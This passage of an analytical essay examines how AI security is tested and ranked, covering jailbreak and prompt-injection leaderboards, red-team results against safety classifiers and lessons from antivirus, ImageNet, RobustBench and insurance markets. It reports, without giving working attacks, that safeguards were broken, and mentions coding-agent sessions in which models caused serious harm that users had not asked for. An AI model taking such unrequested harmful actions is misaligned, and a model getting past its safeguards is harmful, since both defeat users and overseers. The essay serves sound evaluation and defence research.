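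The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) describes a ranking that the alliance runs with the AI security companies Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma. The ranking scores models every day on six qualities, including security. Having several partners makes it harder for any one of them to tilt the results in its own favour, but they may all benefit if customers worry about the models.

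### Where the rankings agree

FAR.AI's leaderboard and F5's August ranking both place Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Because the two organisations have different interests and methods, their agreement is better evidence than either ranking alone.

The results agree less about OpenAI. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, so it couldn't rank one above the other. In July, F5 Labs ranked a downloadable Nvidia model above every current OpenAI flagship, and three Claude models above that. Trajectory's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol but not against Claude. These results could all be right, because Trajectory used prompt injections rather than jailbreaks and the tests covered different sets of OpenAI models.

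F5 also supports its index with results from outside researchers, who tried one new jailbreaking technique on 26 models. The technique worked 71.3% of the time on average, and least often on Claude Haiku 4.5, at 35%. The models that resisted it best were also at the top of F5's ranking, which F5 took as a sign that its score "measures something real".

That is a reasonable argument, but other attack techniques can produce a different ranking. F5 Labs described one in August that succeeded 44.8% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and 89.2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4. Its developers think larger models do worse because they follow instructions more faithfully. If one matching result supports the index, this one should count against it, though less heavily because the models were older. A good overall rank doesn't show that a model is strong against every kind of attack.

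### Lessons from security software

Antivirus companies and their testers have argued about these problems for decades. In 2015 the testing labs AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin withdrew that year's awards from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. Qihoo had submitted versions that used Bitdefender's detection engine, which was off by default in the versions most of its customers had. IIHS prevents this kind of switch by buying cars from dealers.

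Other companies have tried to control what testers publish. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues published a comparison of database programs in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that forbade customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other software companies copied the term, and people still call it a DeWitt clause. In 2003 a New York court ordered Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, to stop using a similar term that also covered reviews.

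An AI developer could use the same kind of term. Because most AI products run on the developer's computers, the developer can also close a tester's account, which Oracle could not do.

The dispute between NSS Labs and CrowdStrike shows that outside testers can get things wrong too. In February 2017, NSS, an American testing company, was about to publish a comparison of security products. CrowdStrike asked a federal court to keep its product out of the comparison, arguing that the test was flawed and that NSS had obtained the software improperly. The judge refused, and NSS published a poor rating. Two years later the companies settled, and NSS withdrew the rating, admitting that its test was incomplete and that the product's preventive features hadn't been turned on. The settlement terms were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how freely NSS made that admission.

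If the admission was accurate, CrowdStrike's knowledge of its own product could have prevented a misleading result. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which security companies and testing labs founded in 2008, tries to use such knowledge through a voluntary standard that asks testers to announce their plans, notify the companies whose products they will test, and let those companies comment. NSS sued AMTSO and several security companies in 2018, alleging that they were using the standard to organise a boycott of testers who didn't follow it. AMTSO denied this, and NSS later dropped the case. Even if the allegation was false, a body that sets rules for testers has a conflict of interest if the companies they test control it.

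Testers who rely on companies to take part face a different risk, which is that the companies may stay out. MITRE, an American nonprofit, recreates the methods of known hacking groups and publishes how security products respond. It doesn't rank the products, but companies have used its results to claim perfect scores. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne stayed out of the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on other work. The number of companies taking part fell from 19 to 11, and buyers could no longer use new results to compare the largest suppliers.

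These cases suggest letting developers respond to tests but not block them. A tester could show a company the configuration before the test and publish the company's objections beside the score. The company could not withhold the product or stop publication.

### What developers can do better

Developers can study data that outsiders can't access. Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had opted in to sharing data, and had a model grade the harm done in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, according to the model's grades.

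This is useful evidence because it comes from actual work. But people may choose manual approval for their riskiest tasks, which would make that mode look worse, and both figures depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Outsiders can't check for either problem without the records. If Anthropic gave a few researchers supervised access to them, the researchers could compare similar tasks in the two modes.

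Developers can also fix the weaknesses a test reveals. Apollo gave Anthropic some of its successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested it with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Of these, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the changes helped against more than the attacks Apollo had shared. The whole pilot lasted two weeks, and a public testing body would struggle to work as quickly.

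Government testers have had similar access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the American and British institutes attacked several early versions of its jailbreak classifiers. They found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used their findings to improve the defences. Neither institute sells a competing product, but both got access through agreements with Anthropic, and the company's account does not give buyers a score they can compare with other developers' scores.

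The case for developer testing is therefore strong when the aim is to find and fix flaws. It is weaker when a company wants to persuade a buyer, because the buyer also needs to know about the tests the company didn't publish and how its rivals would have done.

### Doubts about independent testers

Testers need money, and the people who understand AI attacks best often work for the companies they might test. Gray Swan announced a $40 million investment and said that 11 recent system cards cited its work, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It also publishes rankings of these companies' models. That doesn't show that its results are biased, and a tester caught favouring a client would lose much of its value to its other clients. But readers should know how much of its income comes from each company it ranks. IIHS gets steadier funding from insurers, who want fewer injuries whichever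 carmaker does well.

Individual researchers without commercial ties can still give a partial picture, because they usually publish attacks that work and rarely report failed attempts. A collection of such reports shows which weaknesses exist, but not how common they are or which product has more of them. Rehberger's result, for instance, gives no reason to prefer Codex to Claude Code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute had demonstrated an attack in July that worked on both.

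Legal risk also discourages outside testers. AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around their safeguards, which is what security testers do. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main American law against hacking. That policy doesn't bind private companies, and it less clearly covers someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to see whether it will give dangerous advice.

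In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from American copyright law so that they could test AI systems for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office recommended against it, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from copyright law. A company that wanted outside testing could remove many of those obstacles by promising not to sue or ban researchers who follow published rules. The promise should cover researchers who publish results the company dislikes, since buyers are least likely to get those results from anyone else.

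Premise 2 is also too weak, because it requires only that others can repeat the score. Others could have repeated Trajectory's test exactly and still missed Rehberger's attack. A seller's score deserves more trust when outsiders can rerun the test to check the arithmetic and grading, and when people the seller didn't choose have also had the time, access and legal protection to try new attacks.

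## Whether shared testbeds speed up progress

Premise 3 is that common scores let researchers see which defences work, and so help the field improve faster. Several fields did improve quickly after researchers began sharing tests. But those fields often got more money, more data and faster computers at the same time, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the tests caused it.

### Speech recognition

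In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation. He thought researchers had fallen for impressive theories without checking how well their programs translated. Funding collapsed and took decades to recover. Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that Charles Wayne restarted funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. They think no other kind of programme could have been funded in America at the time.

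From 1987, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organised most of this research around what the linguist Mark Liberman calls common tasks. Every team trains its program on the same data and aims for the same fixed score. A neutral scorer keeps the test data secret and runs each program on it. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wrote the rules for the speech tests. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes plans for an early round with both recordings and live speakers.

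The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the program got wrong, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the speaker said. If someone says "move the red box to the left" and the program writes "move a red box to left", it has made two errors in seven words, an error rate of 29%.

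In Liberman's experience, error rates on a common task fall by a roughly constant percentage each year until they approach a limit set by the task and the data. Most of the progress comes from small improvements. A program that starts with a 40% error rate and makes a fifth fewer errors each year would reach about 13% after five years, though no single year looks like a breakthrough. Teams that used different tests would have trouble noticing such small gains in each other's work, let alone building on them.

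DARPA's tests came with funding, and computers were getting faster, so nobody can say exactly how much the tests contributed. But if Church and Hestness are right that the funding wouldn't have come without the tests, the tests deserve some credit even for progress that came from the funding. According to a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the tests began as protection against fraud, but their most important effects may have been to make it easier for newcomers to join the field and to speed up communication between researchers.

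Supporters of common tasks also point out that machine learning has done best in the fields that used them. But both the progress and the use of common tasks could be due to those fields having problems whose answers are easy to check. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) describes an argument that machine learning advances fastest on such problems, including programming, where software can immediately test an answer. Checking whether a program has transcribed a word correctly is much easier than checking whether a chatbot's reply would help someone build a weapon. AI security may therefore gain less from common tasks than speech recognition did.

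### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 it was the basis of a yearly contest in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. Every team had the same 1.2 million training pictures, and the organisers scored all the programs on the same hidden test set. A program made an error if the right category wasn't among its five best guesses. These were the lowest error rates:

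| Year | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | About 11% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5% of the pictures wrong (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). The test didn't get easier in the later part of this period, because the pictures stayed the same from 2012 (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

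The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a deep learning program, which means it used a neural network with many layers. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep learning program in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one entered in 2012. It beat the runner-up by about ten percentage points. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

The speed of that switch is good evidence that the contest changed what researchers worked on. Neural networks had existed for decades, and most computer vision researchers had ignored them, but a ten-point lead on a test they already trusted was hard to dismiss. The contest also helped smaller ideas spread. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that researchers adopted the training techniques dropout and batch normalisation because they improved results on ImageNet.

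It is harder to say how much later the switch would have come without the contest. AlexNet needed a huge set of labelled pictures and fast graphics chips, and someone who had both might have shown the same result on another test. ImageNet supplied the training pictures as well as the scoring, so a leaderboard that only ranks AI defences would lack the training data that ImageNet gave researchers.

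### New pictures, same ranking

Researchers tuned their programs against the same ImageNet pictures for years, so the programs could have been overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of those pictures rather than getting better at recognising objects in general. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 pictures for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took the pictures from the same website as the originals and from a similar period, and gave the people who checked the labels almost the same instructions.

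They then tested models from the previous decade on both sets, counting only each model's first guess:

| | Original pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, a method that preceded deep learning | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet, the best on the original pictures | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every model did worse on the new pictures, but the ranking hardly changed. If the later models had merely fitted the old pictures, their lead over AlexNet should have shrunk. Instead, PNASNet's lead grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the models, the scores closely followed a straight line:

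new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

An extra point on the original test was therefore worth slightly more than a point on the new one.

Recht and colleagues think the scores fell because the new pictures were slightly harder. They made two more test sets from the same pool, choosing pictures that more of the label-checkers had agreed on. The average score was 12 points lower than on the original test for the first new set, 3 points lower for the second and 2 points higher for the third. All three sets were correctly labelled, so an absolute score depends heavily on which pictures the testers choose.

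The experiment can't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount. But it shows that years of competition on one public test can leave its ranking intact, which is all that premise 1 requires. This may not hold for AI security, where attackers design inputs to fool the system, because the photographs in the experiment weren't designed to fool the models. When Geng and colleagues replaced a fixed prompt injection attack with an adaptive one, a defence that had ranked near the top fell close to the bottom.

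### Adding an attacker

The RobustBench leaderboard, which opened in 2020, is the closest equivalent to ImageNet for classifiers under attack. In its main test, classifiers sort small photographs into ten categories, and the attacker may change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it would label correctly whatever changes the attacker made within that limit. Nobody can check every possible change, so testers run attacks and report the share of pictures still labelled correctly, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy that better attacks can lower.

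By 2020 researchers had broken so many published defences that few people knew which to believe. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argued that this was slowing progress, because nobody could tell good ideas from bad ones without an independent test. They built a test called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures where the earlier ones failed. It needs no manual tuning, which researchers had often done badly.

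Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. All but two did worse than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten points. This is the best evidence for premise 3 in a field with attackers, because outsiders corrected dozens of published results at once by running one standard program.

RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The organisers rerun the test themselves and mark a result as unverified if the developers don't share the classifier. They also exclude three kinds of classifier that tend to make attack programs fail without being much more robust, such as those that add randomness to their answers. They write on the RobustBench website that adaptive attacks "cannot be standardized by definition", but they welcome results from them and publish the lowest score anyone has found.

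A shared testbed needs both standard attacks and attacks aimed at particular defenses. For example, one classifier's developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, cut that to 18.5%, and a simple attack designed for that classifier cut it to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues then added a warning to AutoAttack for results that look similarly unreliable.

These were the best robust accuracies at the end of each year, including those of older classifiers that the organisers tested later:

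| Year | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 75.3% |

Errors fell by about 13% a year over this period, compared with about a third a year on ImageNet between 2010 and 2015. Progress also did not speed up after the RobustBench leaderboard came out in October 2020. The record rose by 22 points between 2018 and that release, and by about nine points over the next four years. Early gains are usually easier, so the leaderboard may still have helped, but these figures don't show that it did.

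The record hasn't improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July that the most robust classifier in the catalogue still scored 75.28%, and that the newest entries for this test dated from 2024. That classifier labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Many researchers had moved on to language models by then, so the halt may partly reflect a loss of interest.

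Cost is another likely reason. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a record of about 74%, achieved by training a larger classifier on 300 million artificial images. It estimates that matching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 leading chips.

Researchers also found a flaw in the test. Some of the altered pictures no longer look like what their labels say, and people in a small trial got about 10% of the altered pictures wrong. If 90% is the realistic maximum, the best classifier has 15 points left to gain rather than 25. Having a fixed score helped researchers find this flaw, because they could ask why progress on it was slowing.

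### Intrusion detection

A shared test can also mislead a field for years. In 1998 and 1999, DARPA sponsored tests of intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. Real network traffic is private, so MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the traffic of an air force base and added attacks to it. Research teams trained their systems on labelled data and then ran them on new data.

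The 1998 results already showed the weakness of learning from known attacks. With ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of the attacks that resembled those in the training data. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in two of the four categories.

In 2000 the security researcher John McHugh published a long critique. His most serious objection was that the laboratory hadn't shown that its simulated traffic resembled real traffic. False alarms happen when a system mistakes something innocent for an attack, so a system that raised ten a day on tidy simulated traffic might raise far more on a real network. McHugh also questioned whether the mix of attacks was realistic.

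In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found that some attack packets had values in a routine field that never appeared in the ordinary traffic, probably because the laboratory had generated the two on different machines. A system could catch those attacks and raise its score by checking that field, but the check would be useless against a real attacker.

Researchers kept using the data anyway. The organisers of a 1999 data-mining contest, the KDD Cup, had built a dataset from the 1998 traffic. A later analysis found that about three-quarters of its records were duplicates, yet papers were still reporting results on it more than a decade after McHugh's critique. A common test is hard to abandon for the same reasons it is useful. The KDD data was free and already labelled, and researchers who switched to another dataset could no longer compare their results with earlier papers.

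The field might not have done better without the DARPA tests, since each team might have used private data with flaws that outsiders could never have found. McHugh, Mahoney and Chan could criticise the DARPA tests because their data or methods were public. But the field lacked someone with the money and authority to replace the data after these criticisms.

### Many benchmarks and few common results

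AI safety has the opposite problem, with many tests but few that everyone uses. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, cites Röttger and colleagues' count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Developers and researchers had used only 12 of them on the leading models by March 2024. The number has kept growing, and a 2026 review by Yu and colleagues covered 210, though the two reviews may have defined safety benchmarks differently.

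Kaiyom and colleagues also checked 24 prominent models against five well-known benchmarks. Developers or benchmark makers had published current results for only 17 of the 120 pairs. Thirteen of the models had no results on any of the five, not even for an earlier version. HarmBench, the one meant for measuring jailbreaks, had current results for three models, all from OpenAI, so readers couldn't use these results to compare the jailbreak resistance of OpenAI's models with that of Anthropic's or Google's.

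Kaiyom and colleagues filled in the missing results by running all five benchmarks on all 24 models. That makes the models easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the missing results had slowed research. There may be so many benchmarks because researchers can't define the problem.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) support that explanation in *Position*, arguing that problems in attacking language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier problems with image classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the picture gets the wrong label, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply. Limits on how much an attacker may change a picture have no obvious equivalent for text. Unannounced updates to commercial models also make results hard to compare.

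Rando and colleagues propose separating two kinds of research. Researchers who want to expose real dangers can attack real products, even if success is hard to define precisely, while those who want to advance the science should choose narrow problems with exact rules, as RobustBench does. They reason that a field that can't solve these narrow problems is unlikely to solve the general one.

One reply is that small changes to pictures were never the real problem, and that researchers are finally working on what matters. RobustBench partly supports both sides, because it let researchers measure their progress accurately, but on a problem that few real attackers care about.

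### Working on what is easy to score

The main danger of a successful benchmark is that it concentrates work on its own test conditions. Of the 186 classifiers in Bunzel's study, 98 were in RobustBench's main test, with its ten categories and 8-step limit. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that at this setting AutoAttack changes pictures so much that even a simple detector can spot nearly all the altered ones. A company might stop these attacks with such a detector instead of a more robust classifier, but that wouldn't improve its place on the leaderboard.

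Attackers also have options that the score leaves out. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) cites these options and attackers' ability to adapt as reasons that common benchmarks suit security less well than other areas of machine learning. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that a good result on RobustBench doesn't guarantee that a classifier is safe to use.

A different critique is that some safety scores mostly measure how capable a model is. In 2024 Richard Ren and others combined each model's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with it, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety without having done any safety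 work. Ren and the others called this "safetywashing".

A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A more capable model may repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users whatever the reason. But testers can't tell from the score whether safety research achieved anything. To find out, they would have to compare models of similar capability, or the same model with and without a particular defence.

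The critique applies less to security. Ren and colleagues found that scores on jailbreak resistance tests followed capability much less closely, so a model that scores well on them probably has some deliberate protection.

### From minutes to hours

Xander Davies leads a team at the UK's AI Security Institute that attacks models from most of the leading developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from late 2025, he compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long, though it had still broken every model it had tried.

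Davies attributes the 40-fold increase to targeted investment by the developers, such as separate filters that look for harmful conversations. In a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were slightly more robust, but the difference was far too small to explain the increase. One model took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biology requests and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. This gap also suggests targeted investment, because greater general ability would probably not have helped so much in biology alone.

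Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". The comparison covers only two models, and the team broke the first with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes included no time spent devising one. Attackers also improve, and if the team was more skilled by the time it attacked the second model, the seven hours understate how much the defences had improved.

Later results suggest that the best defences have kept improving. FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks in two leading models and found none, and a determined expert reportedly needs weeks to get past the safeguards. But these results come from different attackers with different definitions of success, so they can't be combined with Davies's figures into one trend. Davies also saw much less progress on downloadable models, because an attacker can remove their safeguards.

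Rando and colleagues had warned that the field might be making average attacks harder while barely improving resistance to the strongest ones. Davies's figures are evidence of progress against skilled attackers, if progress is measured by how much work a break-in takes. By the stricter standard of whether skilled attackers eventually get through, there had been no progress.

This progress counts against a strong version of premise 3, because it happened without a shared public testbed. MLCommons published its draft jailbreak benchmark only in October 2025, and FAR.AI's leaderboard didn't exist until July 2026. The developers instead had skilled attackers who found weaknesses, reported them privately and helped fix them. Private testing can evidently produce rapid improvement, at least where a developer is willing to pay for it.

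When testing is private, nobody else learns which defences worked. Davies observes that outsiders struggle to follow the state of jailbreaking because developers' documents, academic papers and social media posts conflict. The leading developers already get expert feedback on their own models, so a shared testbed would probably do more for academics and smaller companies. They could see which defences had survived serious attacks and build on those, much as computer vision researchers built on AlexNet.

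## How test results could change what companies release

Premise 4 is that published, comparable scores change what companies release. They did for cars, where manufacturers strengthened the parts that IIHS tested because bad ratings could reduce their sales. In AI, a score could change a product through the developer's reputation, its customers' purchasing rules, insurance or the law.

### Reputation and the Belfer study

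In the simplest case, a testing body publishes a ranking, customers and journalists notice which developers are near the bottom, and those developers strengthen their products before the next round. This works only if developers respond to what outsiders find.

Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that they do in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which came out in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and found 1,120 separate findings about leading models in them. Of these, 211 were bad results for an identifiable model or developer that might point to a serious hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks. The team then searched for public signs that anyone had acted:

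| Type of response | Findings checked | Findings with a response |
|---|---|---|
| Specific and proportionate fix by the company | 179 that met the criteria for significant risk | 25 (14%) |
| Any use by policymakers | 211 | 40 (19%) |
| Binding government action | 211 | 1 |

A fix counted only if the company described it publicly and credited the finding. The fix could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

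Companies didn't necessarily ignore the other 86% of findings. Testers often report flaws privately, and a company that repaired one without saying so would count as not having responded. But customers can't reward a repair they never hear about, and outsiders can't check that it worked. The figures also cover many kinds of hazard and evaluation, so they can't show whether companies respond more to a public ranking than to a report on a single model.

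Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, thinks outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that testing also needs measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the right outsiders, and a duty to fix what testers find. Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

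### Purchasing rules

A large customer can write a minimum score into its contracts, so a seller who falls below it has to improve or lose the sale. This can work even if the wider public doesn't care about security, as long as every seller has taken the same test and enough of them pass.

Many companies ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor describes how the supplier protects data. According to Goldman, Kvist wants AIUC's standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, to play the same role, but it does not do so yet. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises companies that the clearest reason to get certified would be a request from their buyers.

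Buyers seem nervous. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI for fear of errors and malfunctions. It also cites an estimate that more than 500 firms in Britain sell some form of AI assurance, few if any of them accredited by the national accreditation service. A buyer may learn very little about a product from any of these firms' badges.

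Governments are large buyers too, and FAR.AI has suggested that they refuse models below a minimum standard. The American government has shown some willingness to use its contracts to influence suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a June 2026 memorandum that lets the government drop technology suppliers who repeatedly act against the administration's policy. That rule, however, applies to suppliers' conduct rather than their security scores.

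### Insurance priced by test results

Insurers can base premiums on test scores. When a company wants cover against the harm an AI agent might do, the insurer charges less if the agent does well in tests. The company then has a reason to choose a safer agent or add defences, and developers have a reason to supply both.

AIUC's scheme has three parts:

1. **A standard.** AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, covering matters such as security, reliability and privacy. AIUC revises it every quarter.
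2. **Audits.** An outside auditor examines the company's evidence every year, and AIUC tests the agent itself every quarter. The agent has to reach set scores to be certified.
3. **Cover.** The policy pays if the agent causes harm, at a price that reflects how safe the agent is.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, several of whom work for AIUC, set out how a test result could enter the price. In slightly simplified form:

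premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments cover the agent's design, the industry it works in, and the risk that one failure will hit many customers at once.

Suppose an email assistant handles a million messages a year. One in 100,000 is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, and with a 20% profit margin and no adjustments, the insurance premium is $25,000. A filter that halved the success rate would halve the premium, saving $12,500 a year, so it would be worth buying at any price below that.

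Of these numbers, a security test can supply only the 1% success rate. Nobody has good records of how many messages are attacks. Even without that number, an insurer can work out that halving the success rate halves the expected loss, as long as the test tracks what real attackers do. The report itself would use red teaming to estimate how bad a failure could be, and tests of ordinary use to estimate how often failures happen. This approach suits accidents better than attacks, because tests of ordinary use would miss attacks.

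The report also recommends larger discounts for stronger kinds of defence. It contrasts filters, which a creative attacker may get past, with designs such as CaMeL that keep the user's commands separate from untrusted data.

### Whether insurers can make AI safer

AI insurance is too new to show whether discounts change products, so its supporters point to older markets. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists set up a programme to pool data on claims and work out safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices got premium cuts of 15–25%. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Many people credit the programme with much of that fall.

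Cyber insurance is a closer comparison because it also involves attackers who adapt. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which losses from cyberattacks rose about 70% over four years among insured companies and 250% across the whole economy. Insurers may have made their customers more secure, or they may have picked companies that were already careful. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical, partly because criminals may expect payment from a victim they know is insured.

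Two of those sceptics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes companies reduce risk. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that even crude prices help, because a company's premium rises with the amount of risky business it does. Such pricing would discourage some risky activity, but it wouldn't reward a company for choosing the more secure of two products.

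Most insurers don't currently price the risk. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. If an agent leaks a client's data, the insurer might have to pay under an ordinary cyber policy, even though it didn't ask about the agent when setting the premium. The 90% figure, which the report takes from another source, can only be a rough estimate, since the report also quotes a view that insurers don't know how exposed they are.

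Nearly half of the underwriters in a survey of the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys differed in both their questions and their respondents, but the gap suggests that underwriters may be too relaxed about AI risk.

Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports that some people in the industry think the warnings are overstated, and that AIUC would profit from a bigger market for AI cover. Some insurers have begun excluding AI from their ordinary policies. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask for a security score, so insurance can influence what companies release only if they then buy separate AI cover. Current policies pay at most $50 million.

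Even then, insurance would put more pressure on companies that use AI models than on the models' developers. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, because one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. Trout adds that OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy as much cover as they need, and expects the largest developers to insure themselves.

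Insurance also suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. If a prompt injection makes a company's email assistant leak secrets, the company suffers the loss and can claim for it. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot to plan a crime, the victims are strangers, and the developer's insurer pays only if a court holds the developer liable.

Some observers worry about AIUC's position because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. The company seeking certification chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The strength of that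 incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. The incentive also doesn't protect a buyer whose agent the certificate doesn't cover.

### Law

A law can require a minimum score, as some do for cars, or it can require companies to publish information and let outsiders inspect them. American states have so far chosen the second approach. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, companies design their own safety practices but must disclose the evidence, which government bodies have the power to check. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the aim is to produce evidence for later policies, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

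From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Courts can also use test results without a new law. American judges often decide whether someone was negligent by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. In the usual notation, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution when:

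*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the amount by which it reduces the chance of harm, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a $10,000 filter would have cut the yearly chance of a $1 million theft from 3% to 1%. It would have prevented an expected loss of $20,000, so the company should have bought it. A shared test that compares products with and without the filter would help a court estimate *P*.

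Trout and colleagues expect American courts to turn to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a free government document that recommends testing but sets no passing scores.

Private standards can become law. UL, which insurers founded in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires, published a standard in 1996 for devices that cut the power when faulty wiring sparks. The American electrical code began to require the devices three years later. House fires involving electrical faults fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements may have contributed.

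### Who would run the tests

The British and American governments already have skilled testers. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes its mission as giving governments evidence about how safe the leading systems are. It could run a common test, but rating products for buyers would be a different job.

CAISI's role in the United States is less settled. The CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course Increasing Oversight of AI* describes an agreement under which the government tests leading models before release. Then in June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order has the National Security Agency decide which models qualify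 and set up the review, and Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the order gave CAISI no role. It also tells agencies to develop benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities, but not for their resistance to attack.

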